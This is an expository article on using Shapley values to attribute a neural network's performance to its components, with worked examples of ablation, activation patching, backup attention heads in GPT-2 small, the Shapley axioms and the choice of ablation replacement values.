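# Shapley values for neurons, attention heads and circuit components

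## Network components, ablation and cooperative games

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the payoff of joint work among the participants. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can obtain by working together and how they might share it. Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule decades later. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, sort the uses they found into three groups, which divide a model's performance among its input features, its training examples or its internal parts. In the third group, the parts of a neural network are the participants and the network's performance is the payoff.

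### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. Nobody assigns functions to the parts in advance, so researchers need experiments to find out which part matters for what.

The neuron is the smallest part that people usually study. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a single number, its activation. Image networks group their neurons into convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs. Inception-v3, the image classifier on which Ghorbani and Zou ran their main experiments, has 17,216 filters before its final layer.

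Most language models use a different design, the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has a block of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can attend to, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match best. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in this block as a pair of weight vectors, one for the pattern that activates it and one for what it adds to the token's representation. Heads and feed-forward blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every block reads and adds its output to. Because the stream is a sum, each head's contribution is a separate term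 that researchers can remove or replace.

An edge connects one part's output to another part's input. Because every later block reads from the same stream, a transformer has far more edges than heads. Some recent models also contain experts, which are alternative feed-forward blocks. The network uses only a few of them for any given token.

A component is any internal part of a network that a researcher chooses to treat as one unit. The examples in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) range from a single neuron to a whole transformer layer. The choice matters because a researcher can't learn anything about the neurons in the next block from an attention head's score alone.

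### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests what a component does by replacing its output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, while the weights of the rest of the network stay fixed. Li and Janson measure the component's importance as the ablated model's loss on a task minus the intact model's loss. The replacement value can be zero, the component's average output, its output on another input, or a constant found by optimization, and the choice can change the measured importance a good deal.

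Activation patching is a more targeted form of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves every component's output. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces one component's output with the saved one, and checks how far the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". She repeats this for each component. Because both sentences are in English and concern a landmark, only components that handle the difference between the two landmarks can produce an effect, whereas ablation disturbs everything a component contributes. Patching therefore misses components that do the same thing for both sentences, even if the model cannot do without them.

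The usual procedure with either tool is one-at-a-time patching, also called leave-one-out, which ablates or patches each component alone, leaves the rest of the network intact, and scores the component by the change in the result. It needs about one run of the network per component, so, as Zhang and colleagues note, the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. That is a lot of computation for a large model, but it is the least any test needs if it intervenes on the components directly.

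### Two components that can do the same job

Suppose two components, A and B, feed the output of a small network, and the output is correct whenever at least one of them supplies the right information. Ablating only one leaves the other to supply it, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Ablating one component at a time therefore gives both a score of zero. Ablating both makes the network fail completely, so a researcher who relied on the individual scores and deleted both components as useless would break it.

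Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an OR gate, and they point out that running the test in the opposite direction helps. The reversed test starts from a run on a corrupted input, where both A and B carry the wrong information, and restores one of them at a time. Restoring either one recovers the correct output, so the test finds both. But if the output needs A and B at once (an AND gate), the reversed test misses both, because restoring either one alone achieves nothing, whereas corrupting either one breaks the output. A researcher facing an unfamiliar network does not know which arrangement it contains. Even when the restoring test finds both components of the OR gate, it assigns each of them the network's full accuracy, for a total of 200 per cent.

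Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found something close to the OR gate in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied the model on sentences that introduce two people and stop just before the name of the one who is given something. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". They measured its success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. Three heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads. A backup component is one that takes over some of another's work when the other is ablated.

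Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the same heads. Ablating the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each head singly. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a component that does nothing can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score built from those measurements can tell them apart. In GPT-2 small, the single-ablation score was only slightly better than chance at identifying the eight backups (0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

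Heimersheim and Nanda observe that backups seem to compensate only in part, about 70 per cent in one measurement they cite, so ablating the original component still has a visible, though smaller, effect. Researchers also disagree about what the backups are doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases the push. On either reading, the effect of ablating a component depends on what the rest of the network does at the time, and ablating components in combination is the way to learn about that dependence.

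### Games with players who cooperate

Testing components in combination produces many measurements, instead of the one per component that one-at-a-time patching gives, and researchers must then combine them into a score for each component. Game theorists had worked on this problem long before anyone applied their work to neural networks.

Suppose Ana and Ben are carpenters who share a lathe that only one person can use at a time, and Chloe varnishes chairs. Either carpenter alone makes chairs worth 60 a day, and the two together make no more than that. If Chloe varnishes the chairs, they are worth 90. Chloe alone earns nothing because she has no chairs to varnish.

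| Who comes to work | The day's takings |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| Ana | 60 |
| Ben | 60 |
| Chloe | 0 |
| Ana and Ben | 60 |
| Ana and Chloe | 90 |
| Ben and Chloe | 90 |
| all three | 90 |

This table describes a cooperative game whose players are the three workers. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set, so there are eight coalitions. The value function, also called the characteristic function, assigns each coalition a number, here its takings. By convention, the empty coalition gets zero.

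The workshop could divide the 90 by paying each worker what the day would lose by their absence. Ana and Ben, who made the chairs, would then get nothing and Chloe would get 30, so the payments would add up to only a third of the takings. This is leave-one-out, and it has the same fault here as in the OR gate. Paying each worker what they could earn alone would require 120, which is more than the workshop has. The problem is that Ana's contribution depends on who is already there. She adds 60 if she arrives first, nothing if Ben is already there, and 90 if only Chloe is. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change the player makes by joining it, and the Shapley value averages these contributions over every order in which the players could arrive. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists four conditions on a fair division, including that the shares add up to the whole,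 and notes that only the Shapley value meets all four.

### The network as a game

Ghorbani and Zou apply this scheme directly to a network, with its components as the players. A coalition is the set of components left intact while all the others are ablated, and its value is the network's resulting performance. They do not retrain the network for each coalition, because even a little retraining for every subset would take far too much compute. The value therefore measures how well the trained network performs without the ablated components, not how well a smaller network might have learned to perform. The payoff can be anything computed from the network's outputs, such as its accuracy, its loss, or the difference in its performance between groups of people. Each of these defines a separate game, and a filter with a large share in one may have a small share in another.

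Unlike an empty workshop, which earns nothing, a network with every component ablated still produces an output. A classifier with a thousand equally common classes will then be right about once in a thousand tries. The players therefore share the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) writes the total this way for a very small game, in which the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head divide the head's importance among themselves. Each input carries information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes another variant, the "neuron explainability game", in which the players are only the neurons in the last layer of the network's encoder. A component's Shapley value is therefore defined only for a particular set of players, ablation method and payoff.

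With few players, one can test every coalition. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 small heads involved in the Mary-and-John task, using the logit difference as the payoff. Head 9.9, one of the three name movers, lowered the logit difference by 0.052 when added to the empty coalition (the other nine heads ablated). That result alone makes the head look irrelevant or slightly harmful. Across all coalitions, its marginal contribution ranged from −0.271 to +0.534, depending on which other heads were present. The model's 144 heads would form 2<sup>144</sup> coalitions, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>, which is too many to run.

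Circuits, an older idea in interpretability research, can also be described in terms of games. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. They tested it by measuring its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87 per cent of the performance.

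A circuit made of components is one coalition, and its faithfulness is measured by comparing that coalition's row of the table with the last row. A circuit can be faithful without including every head the model uses. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit that omitted the backup heads, among others, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. They illustrate the reason with two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR, where either one alone is perfectly faithful although the model uses both. One-at-a-time patching uses the rows in which exactly one component is missing. The Shapley value uses every row and reduces them to one number per component.

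Finding each component's share of the network's performance is separate from interpreting that share. Chloe's share of the 90 would be the same if she painted the chairs instead of varnishing them, as long as the payoffs didn't change.

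## The Shapley formula and its axioms

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and produces the right output only if C and at least one of A and B are intact. C might be a head that copies a name to the output, while A and B are heads that can each determine which name C copies. The payoff is 1 for the right output and 0 for a wrong one.

To find the Shapley values, a researcher ablates all three components, restores them one at a time and records how much the payoff rises at each step. She can restore them in six different orders.

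| Order of restoration | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C completes a working set in four of the six orders, and A and B do so in one order each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. One-at-a-time patching gives C a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, because the network still works when only A or only B is removed. Those scores also add up to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal that patching has missed the contributions of A and B.

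### Two ways to write the formula

Let N be the set of all n components, and let v(S) be the payoff when only the coalition S is intact. The Shapley value of component i, in the form given by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, is

φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/n!) Σ<sub>π</sub> [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over every order π of the components, and P is the set of components that come before i in that order. n! (n factorial) is 1 × 2 × … × n, the number of possible orders.

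Many orders put the same components ahead of i in a different sequence, and they all repeat the same marginal contribution. Grouping them gives the other common form:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The weight is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those members and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the components after i. With three components, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the coalition of two has 1/3. Component A changes the payoff only when it joins the coalition {C}, so its value is 1/6, as in the table.

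Ghorbani and Zou write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of that size. This is the probability of drawing a particular coalition if we first pick a size from 0 to n − 1, all equally likely, and then pick a coalition of that size at random. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

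The Shapley formula gives more weight to each very small or very large coalition than to each medium-sized one. In the ten-head game that Aghilar and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, the empty coalition carries a tenth of the weight in each head's value, while any particular coalition of four heads carries 1/1,260. A head's value therefore depends substantially on its effect in an almost completely ablated network, although the network never runs in that state in normal use.

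### Four conditions on the shares

The four conditions on a fair division that only the Shapley value meets are known as its axioms.

The null-player axiom gives a value of zero to a component that doesn't change the payoff of any coalition it joins. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose weights are all zero. A dormant backup head is not a null player, because it adds to the payoff of coalitions that lack the head it backs up.

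Symmetry gives two components equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, as A and B do in the three-component game.

Additivity requires that if v and w are value functions on the same components, a component's share of v + w equals its share of v plus its share of w. A test score is usually an average over many inputs, so additivity lets a researcher compute the shares for each input and average them. Ghorbani and Zou imagine a medical model used at several hospitals that are not allowed to share their patients' data. Each hospital can compute the neurons' contributions on its own patients, and anyone can then combine the results.

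Additivity also gives a quick way to divide the takings of the carpenters' workshop, because that game is the sum of two simpler ones. The first pays 60 if either carpenter comes to work, and Ana and Ben split this equally. The second pays 30 if Chloe and at least one carpenter come to work. This is the three-component game multiplied by 30, so Ana and Ben get 5 each and Chloe gets 20. In total, Ana and Ben get 35 each and Chloe gets 20.

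Efficiency requires the shares to add up to what the components achieve together, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. The formula guarantees this because restoring the components in any order takes the network from fully ablated to intact, so the changes in v along the way sum to v(N) − v(∅). One-at-a-time scores fell short of the total in the workshop, and they can also overshoot it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a game that is worth 1 only if all n players are present. One-at-a-time scoring would credit each player with the full 1, for a total of n.

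Ghorbani and Zou state a slightly different requirement, that the values sum to V(N), the performance of the intact network. This holds only if the fully ablated network scores zero. For Inception-v3 the discrepancy is only about 0.1 percentage points. It is larger for their SqueezeNet, which classifies faces by gender with 98 per cent accuracy. The test images divide roughly 40 to 60 between the two classes, so a network that gives the same answer for every face scores about 40 or 60 per cent. If the fully ablated network does this, the values for accuracy on those images would sum to about 58 or 38 percentage points rather than 98.

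### Why only one rule fits

Ghorbani and Zou reproduce Shapley's 1953 proof with neurons as the players. The proof begins with unanimity games, in which the payoff is 1 whenever every component in a given set R is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside R never change the payoff, so the null-player axiom gives them nothing. The members of R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|R|. If the payoff is d instead of 1, the same axioms require each member's share to be d/|R|.

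The proof then shows that every game is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a suitable number. That number is the Harsanyi dividend of the set R, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of R's payoff that no smaller coalition inside R accounts for:

d(R) = v(R) − (the sum of d(T) over every smaller set T inside R)

Additivity now settles the matter. A component's share of the whole game must be the sum of its shares of the unanimity games, and those shares are already fixed:

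φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ d(R)/|R|, summed over every set R that contains i

Any rule that meets the four axioms must give this answer, and some algebra turns it back into the weighted sum over coalitions.

In the three-component game, no component achieves anything alone, so each has a dividend of 0 on its own. The pairs A–C and B–C each have a dividend of 1, and the pair A–B has a dividend of 0. The full set has a payoff of 1, but the dividends of its pairs already sum to 2, so its own dividend is −1, which corrects for counting the same success twice. C's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and A's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

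The empty set also has a dividend, v(∅). Because the set has no members, no player receives this dividend, so Ghorbani and Zou's stated total is too large by v(∅).

The theorem assumes that each component is either intact or ablated. If components can be partly active, other rules, such as the Aumann–Shapley method, meet the same conditions.

### A network that computes a maximum

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, tested how much the axioms help with pruning, which means deleting a network's least useful units to make it smaller and faster. They used a network small enough to understand completely. It takes two numbers between 0 and 10 and outputs the larger. It has four hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

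The design uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Unit C supplies half the sum. Unit A supplies half the gap when the second number is larger, and unit B does so when the first is larger. Unit D contributes nothing to the output. Because the network's workings are known, Ancona and colleagues could say in advance that a sensible scoring method should mark D as safe to delete and give A and B equal scores, above zero but below C's, since the network still works on half of all inputs when only one of A and B is removed.

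They then applied four scores other researchers had proposed for pruning, and each broke at least one requirement. The weight norm, which adds up the sizes of the weights attached to a unit, does not identify D as useless. It also gives A and B different scores because it ignores how later weights rescale their outputs. The average percentage of zeros (APoZ) measures how often a unit is inactive, on the theory that often inactive units matter little. It also fails to identify D as useless, because D is active but has no effect on anything after it.

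The other two scores rely on gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a unit's activation changed very slightly. Sensitivity is the size of that gradient, and the Taylor score multiplies the gradient by the activation. Both give useful units a score of zero because the network's answers are already perfect. Its squared error is therefore at its minimum, and a tiny change in any activation has almost no effect on it. Deleting a unit is a large change, and the gradient doesn't measure its effect.

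Computing the Shapley values requires the mean squared error of each coalition. D never affects this error, so the eight coalitions of A, B and C are enough.

| Units left intact | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 50.00 |
| A alone, or B alone | 39.58 |
| A and B | 29.17 |
| C alone | 4.17 |
| C with A, or C with B | 2.08 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

If the payoff is the reduction in error, the Shapley values are 6.25 each for A and B, 37.5 for C and 0 for D. They add up to 50, the full difference between the ablated and the intact network, and they meet all four requirements. A reduces the error by 10.42 when restored first but by only 2.08 when C is already there. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so a unit's reduction is largest when it is restored first. A and C have a joint dividend of −8.33, and each gets half of it.

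However, the example is weaker evidence for the Shapley value than it may seem, because one-at-a-time ablation, which is not among the four scores compared, also meets every requirement. It gives 2.08 each to A and B, 29.17 to C and 0 to D, although these scores add up to only 33.33 of the 50. The example does show that scores based on weights, activity or gradients can go wrong even in a four-unit network. The case for testing combinations of components has to come from games like the one with A, B and C above, where single ablations miss something essential.

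The four axioms also don't guarantee Ancona and colleagues' requirement that every useful unit get a score above zero. Efficiency only requires some unit to get a non-zero score if the total is not zero. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of neurons that help when both are present or both are absent, and do harm when only one is present. Suppose the payoff is 1 in the first two cases and 0 when only one is present. Each neuron then lowers the payoff by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of exactly 0, even though ablating either one alone drops the payoff from 1 to 0.

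*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives similar examples for the input features of classifiers. Some features of "paramount importance" for a prediction get a value of zero, while others that play no part in explaining it get the largest value. The null-player axiom assigns zero to useless components, but people easily misread it to mean that any component with a value of zero is useless.

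### The dispute over additivity

The null-player and symmetry axioms are fairly easy to accept. Additivity is harder to defend, and game theorists had doubts about it before anyone applied it to machine learning. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In a game among people, it's hard to see why my fair share of two combined ventures should have any simple relation to my fair share of one.

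Additivity is partly justified for neural networks, since a test score is an average over inputs and researchers have good reason to want shares that average in the same way. But the uniqueness proof also applies additivity to the unanimity games, which nobody measures and which may not correspond to any test that one could run on the network. A researcher can therefore want additivity across test images without accepting it for every game used in the proof.

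Kumar and colleagues show that, without additivity, the remaining axioms also allow a rule that gives nothing to null players and divides the total equally among all the others. This rule is nearly useless, since in the maximum network it would give A, B and C 16.67 each, and we would learn only that all three do something. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed for informative shares when a model's output is a sum of separate contributions, but they object that the Shapley value becomes just as uninformative when the output is a product.

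Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Replacing any input with its average makes the product zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero payoff, and every input gets the same share. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5. But raising the first input by 1 raises the output by 0.1, while raising the second by 1 raises it by 10. The equal shares don't show which input to adjust.

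Additivity does not cause the equal split in this example. When only the full coalition has a nonzero value, all the players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency alone force this result. The product would also give different shares if the replacement value were not zero. The example does show that the Shapley value measures how much the presence of a part matters, rather than how much a change in it would matter.

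In 1985, H. Peyton Young published a proof of uniqueness that does not use additivity. He kept symmetry and efficiency and replaced the other two axioms with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, the player's share must be at least as large too. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) cites both Young's paper and Shapley's as sources for the value.

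Kumar and colleagues' equal-split rule breaks Young's condition. Suppose two components independently add 10 points of accuracy each, so each gets 10 points of credit. If further training weakens one until it adds only 2, the equal-split rule gives both components 6, and the unchanged one loses 4 points because the other got weaker. Young's condition rules this out, and it is much easier to defend for a network than the axiom about adding hypothetical games. Anyone who still objects to the Shapley value has to reject one of Young's three conditions instead.

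### Giving up symmetry or efficiency

Some researchers give up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and others to average over only some of the orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. This is appealing for networks, because their early layers feed later ones. But the results depend heavily on which orders the researcher allows. In the three-component game, if C must come first, A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing, but if C must come last, it gets everything. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior assumptions as a serious limitation.

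The objections to efficiency are more basic. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, questions why importance should add up to a fixed total, particularly when the parts interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the objection and warns that forcing the shares to add up may distort them. The earlier critique also includes the question "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" Ancona and colleagues have an answer for networks: the value is the average extra loss from deleting a unit when a random set of other units is already deleted. This gives the number a definite meaning, but one that depends on how the formula draws the random set.

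The Banzhaf value, the best-known rule that does not satisfy efficiency, draws the set differently. It is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions to all 2<sup>n−1</sup> coalitions of the others, which is the same as tossing a coin for every other component to decide whether it stays intact. The rule comes from the study of voting, where the American Mathematical Society's *Theoretical Mathematics Finds Use in Economics* notes that there are many ways to measure a voter's power besides the one based on Shapley's work.

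In the three-component game, A helps only one of the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. B also gets 1/4, and C gets 3/4. These values sum to 1.25, although the payoff is 1. The Banzhaf value satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms, and here it ranks the components in the same order as the Shapley value. It gives each member of R a share d(R)/2<sup>|R|−1</sup> of the dividend d(R), while the Shapley value gives each member d(R)/|R|. The two values agree when components interact only in pairs, as in the maximum network, but can differ when three or more interact.

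With Banzhaf values, the researcher can no longer read the scores as shares of the payoff. If a network needs all ten of its components, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of 1/512, so the Banzhaf values add up to only about 2 per cent of the payoff. She could rescale them to add up to 1, but the scaling factor differs from one payoff to the next, so the rescaled scores would no longer satisfy additivity.

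This may not matter to someone who only wants to rank a few heads. In a large network, the Banzhaf value has a more practical problem because it includes each filter in a coalition with probability one half. With 17,216 filters, nearly every coalition would contain between 8,400 and 8,800 of them, and Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 fails after the random removal of only about 10 per cent of its filters. Almost every marginal contribution would therefore be measured on a network that no longer works, and the Banzhaf values would be close to zero regardless of what the filters do in the intact network. The Shapley formula gives a tenth of its weight to coalitions with at least nine-tenths of the filters, where the network still classifies images and removing one more filter can still affect its performance.

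## What it means to remove a component

The uniqueness proof assumes that every coalition already has a value. The axioms determine how to divide the total, but not how the researcher computes those values. Two people who apply the formula to the same heads of the same model can therefore get different shares, and both can be correct for the values they used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for scoring input features, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution and traces much of the later disagreement to its ambiguity.

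For a network, the two main choices are the replacement value and the payoff.

### Five replacement values

Let A(x) be the normal output of component A on the input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when a replaces A(x). The outputs of components after A can change as a result. The common kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of a.

| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
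| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X)], the average over the inputs X of the task |
| Resample | A(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x |
| Optimal | a* = argmin<sub>a</sub> E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

In the last row, M(X) is the intact network's prediction and L is a loss that measures how far the ablated network's prediction is from it. The optimal constant a* minimizes this loss on average. No formula gives it directly, so Li and Janson, who proposed the method, start with a* at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

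Counterfactual ablation is also called activation patching. In the Mary-and-John task, π(x) is the input sentence x with different names. The other four replacement values carry no information about x, but A(π(x)) does, because π(x) shares most of its words with x. Li and Janson therefore call counterfactual ablation a partial ablation.

### Two scores for the same component

Suppose a network's output is a + c, where a and c are the contributions of two components. On the current input, a is 2 and c is 1. Over all inputs, a averages 2 and c averages 0.

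| Components intact | Output, zero ablation | Output, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 3 |
| a and c | 3 | 3 |

The components don't interact, so each makes the same marginal contribution in either order, and its Shapley value equals its single-ablation score. Component a has a value of 2 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation, while component c has a value of 1 under both. The choice of ablation therefore reverses the ranking and changes the total to be divided from 3 to 1, although both divisions satisfy all the axioms.

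*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on the current input into the head's average output and the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, a's output is all average and c's is all deviation.

Which score is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an objection to zero ablation from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. A head might add 100 to the residual stream on every input, and setting it to zero could wreck the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the input. Under mean ablation that head is a null player. In the same study, mean-ablating the first-layer heads of a small transformer raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to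 0.0002, so those heads' outputs barely depend on their input. This doesn't show whether the model needs the constants they supply.

For someone who wants to shrink a network, zero ablation corresponds to deleting a component, and mean ablation corresponds to replacing it with a stored constant. In the example, they can discard the component that computes a, provided they keep the number 2. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) permanently removes components from GPT-2 small.

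The choice can also change how components seem to interact. In the maximum network, Ancona and colleagues' errors are computed with ablated units set to zero. If each ablated unit outputs its average instead, the total to be divided falls from 50 to 5.56. The shares become 0.69 each for A and B and 4.17 for C, which happen to be in the same proportions as before. But with zeros, restoring A lowers the error most when A is restored first. With averages, restoring A while B is still ablated doesn't lower the error at all, and restoring whichever of the two comes second lowers it by the pair's full 1.39. A researcher looking for units that need each other would therefore find A and B when using averages but not when using zeros.

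### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing A(x) can hurt a network. Deletion is the loss of the information that A carried about x, and only this loss measures what A contributes. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The replacement may make the network treat x as some other input, or it may conflict with the outputs of the intact components, so that later layers receive a mixture they were not trained to handle.

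They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, with different labels, and that relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. If A's information disappeared and the network responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts A(x′) while the network is processing x, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. A(x′) is a normal output for A, so keeping the replacement within the component's usual range does not prevent spoofing.

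The optimal constant a* is meant to remove as much spoofing as possible. It gives the lowest expected loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. None of these replacements carries information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all of the loss above that of a* to spoofing. They concede that some spoofing may remain under a*, because a component that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value.

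However, a small loss doesn't prove that the measurement is right, because the method chooses its constant to make the loss small. Li and Janson admit that the constant may activate mechanisms that the intact network did not rely on for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. I am less sure, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small are dormant mechanisms on the very task they tested.

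### Six ablations of GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. They measured the loss gap, or how far the ablated model's predictions move from the intact model's. They compared the other methods against counterfactual ablation, reasoning that changing only the names minimizes conflicts with the rest of the sentence. They also tried counterfactual mean ablation, a variant that averages a component's output over the edited sentences.

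| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

The median component's optimal gap is about a ninth of its zero-ablation gap. Li and Janson attribute most of the zero-ablation gap to the harm done by the zeros themselves. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from optimal ablation, which matters more for interpretability work because that work often needs only the ranking.

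In the last row, the optimal gap for the median component is 88.9 per cent of the counterfactual gap, but on average the counterfactual gap is more than eight times as large. A small number of components must therefore have very large counterfactual gaps. Spoofing could explain this, because a head that copies names may actively push a wrong name when its output is replaced with its output from a sentence about other people. If so, the counterfactual gap overstates the importance of some of the components that interest researchers most.

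The scores also depend on the data. Li and Janson's sentences for this task come from several templates, so resample ablation often replaces a component's output on one sentence structure with its output on another. On a second task, where the model completes the end year of an event, every prompt follows one template, and the loss from resample ablation is comparatively low.

All the numbers in the table come from ablating one component at a time. Li and Janson note that Shapley averaging can be used with optimal ablation, as with any other kind, but they did not try it. No published study seems to have repeated their comparison using Shapley values.

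Gong and colleagues come closest to this. They tested how well different rankings pick out the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small. The single-ablation score of 0.603 reported above used zeros. It rises to 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampling and 0.699 with random noise matched to each head's mean and spread. A ranking that measures each head while others are also ablated scores between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement methods. Here, testing heads in combination helped more than any change of replacement value. But the result covers only one task and only the order of the heads, and their shares could differ several-fold between replacement methods even if the order stayed the same.

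### What changes when many components are missing

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same weight. For a head in GPT-2 small, this means that at least 72 of the other 143 heads are removed in half of the sampled coalitions. Later layers then receive a residual stream in which dozens of terms have been replaced, a state that never arose in training.

People usually describe this as taking the network "out of distribution" and prefer replacements that stay close to normal activations. Li and Janson argue that this idea fits internal components badly. The outputs of a network's components nearly determine one another, so replacing even one of them produces a combination that would practically never occur normally. They ask instead whether the replacement misleads the later layers. By that standard, a coalition with a hundred components set to constants could be much less harmful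 than one with a single swapped head. I think this is a better test, but it is much harder to apply because there is no direct way to check whether a vector is misleading.

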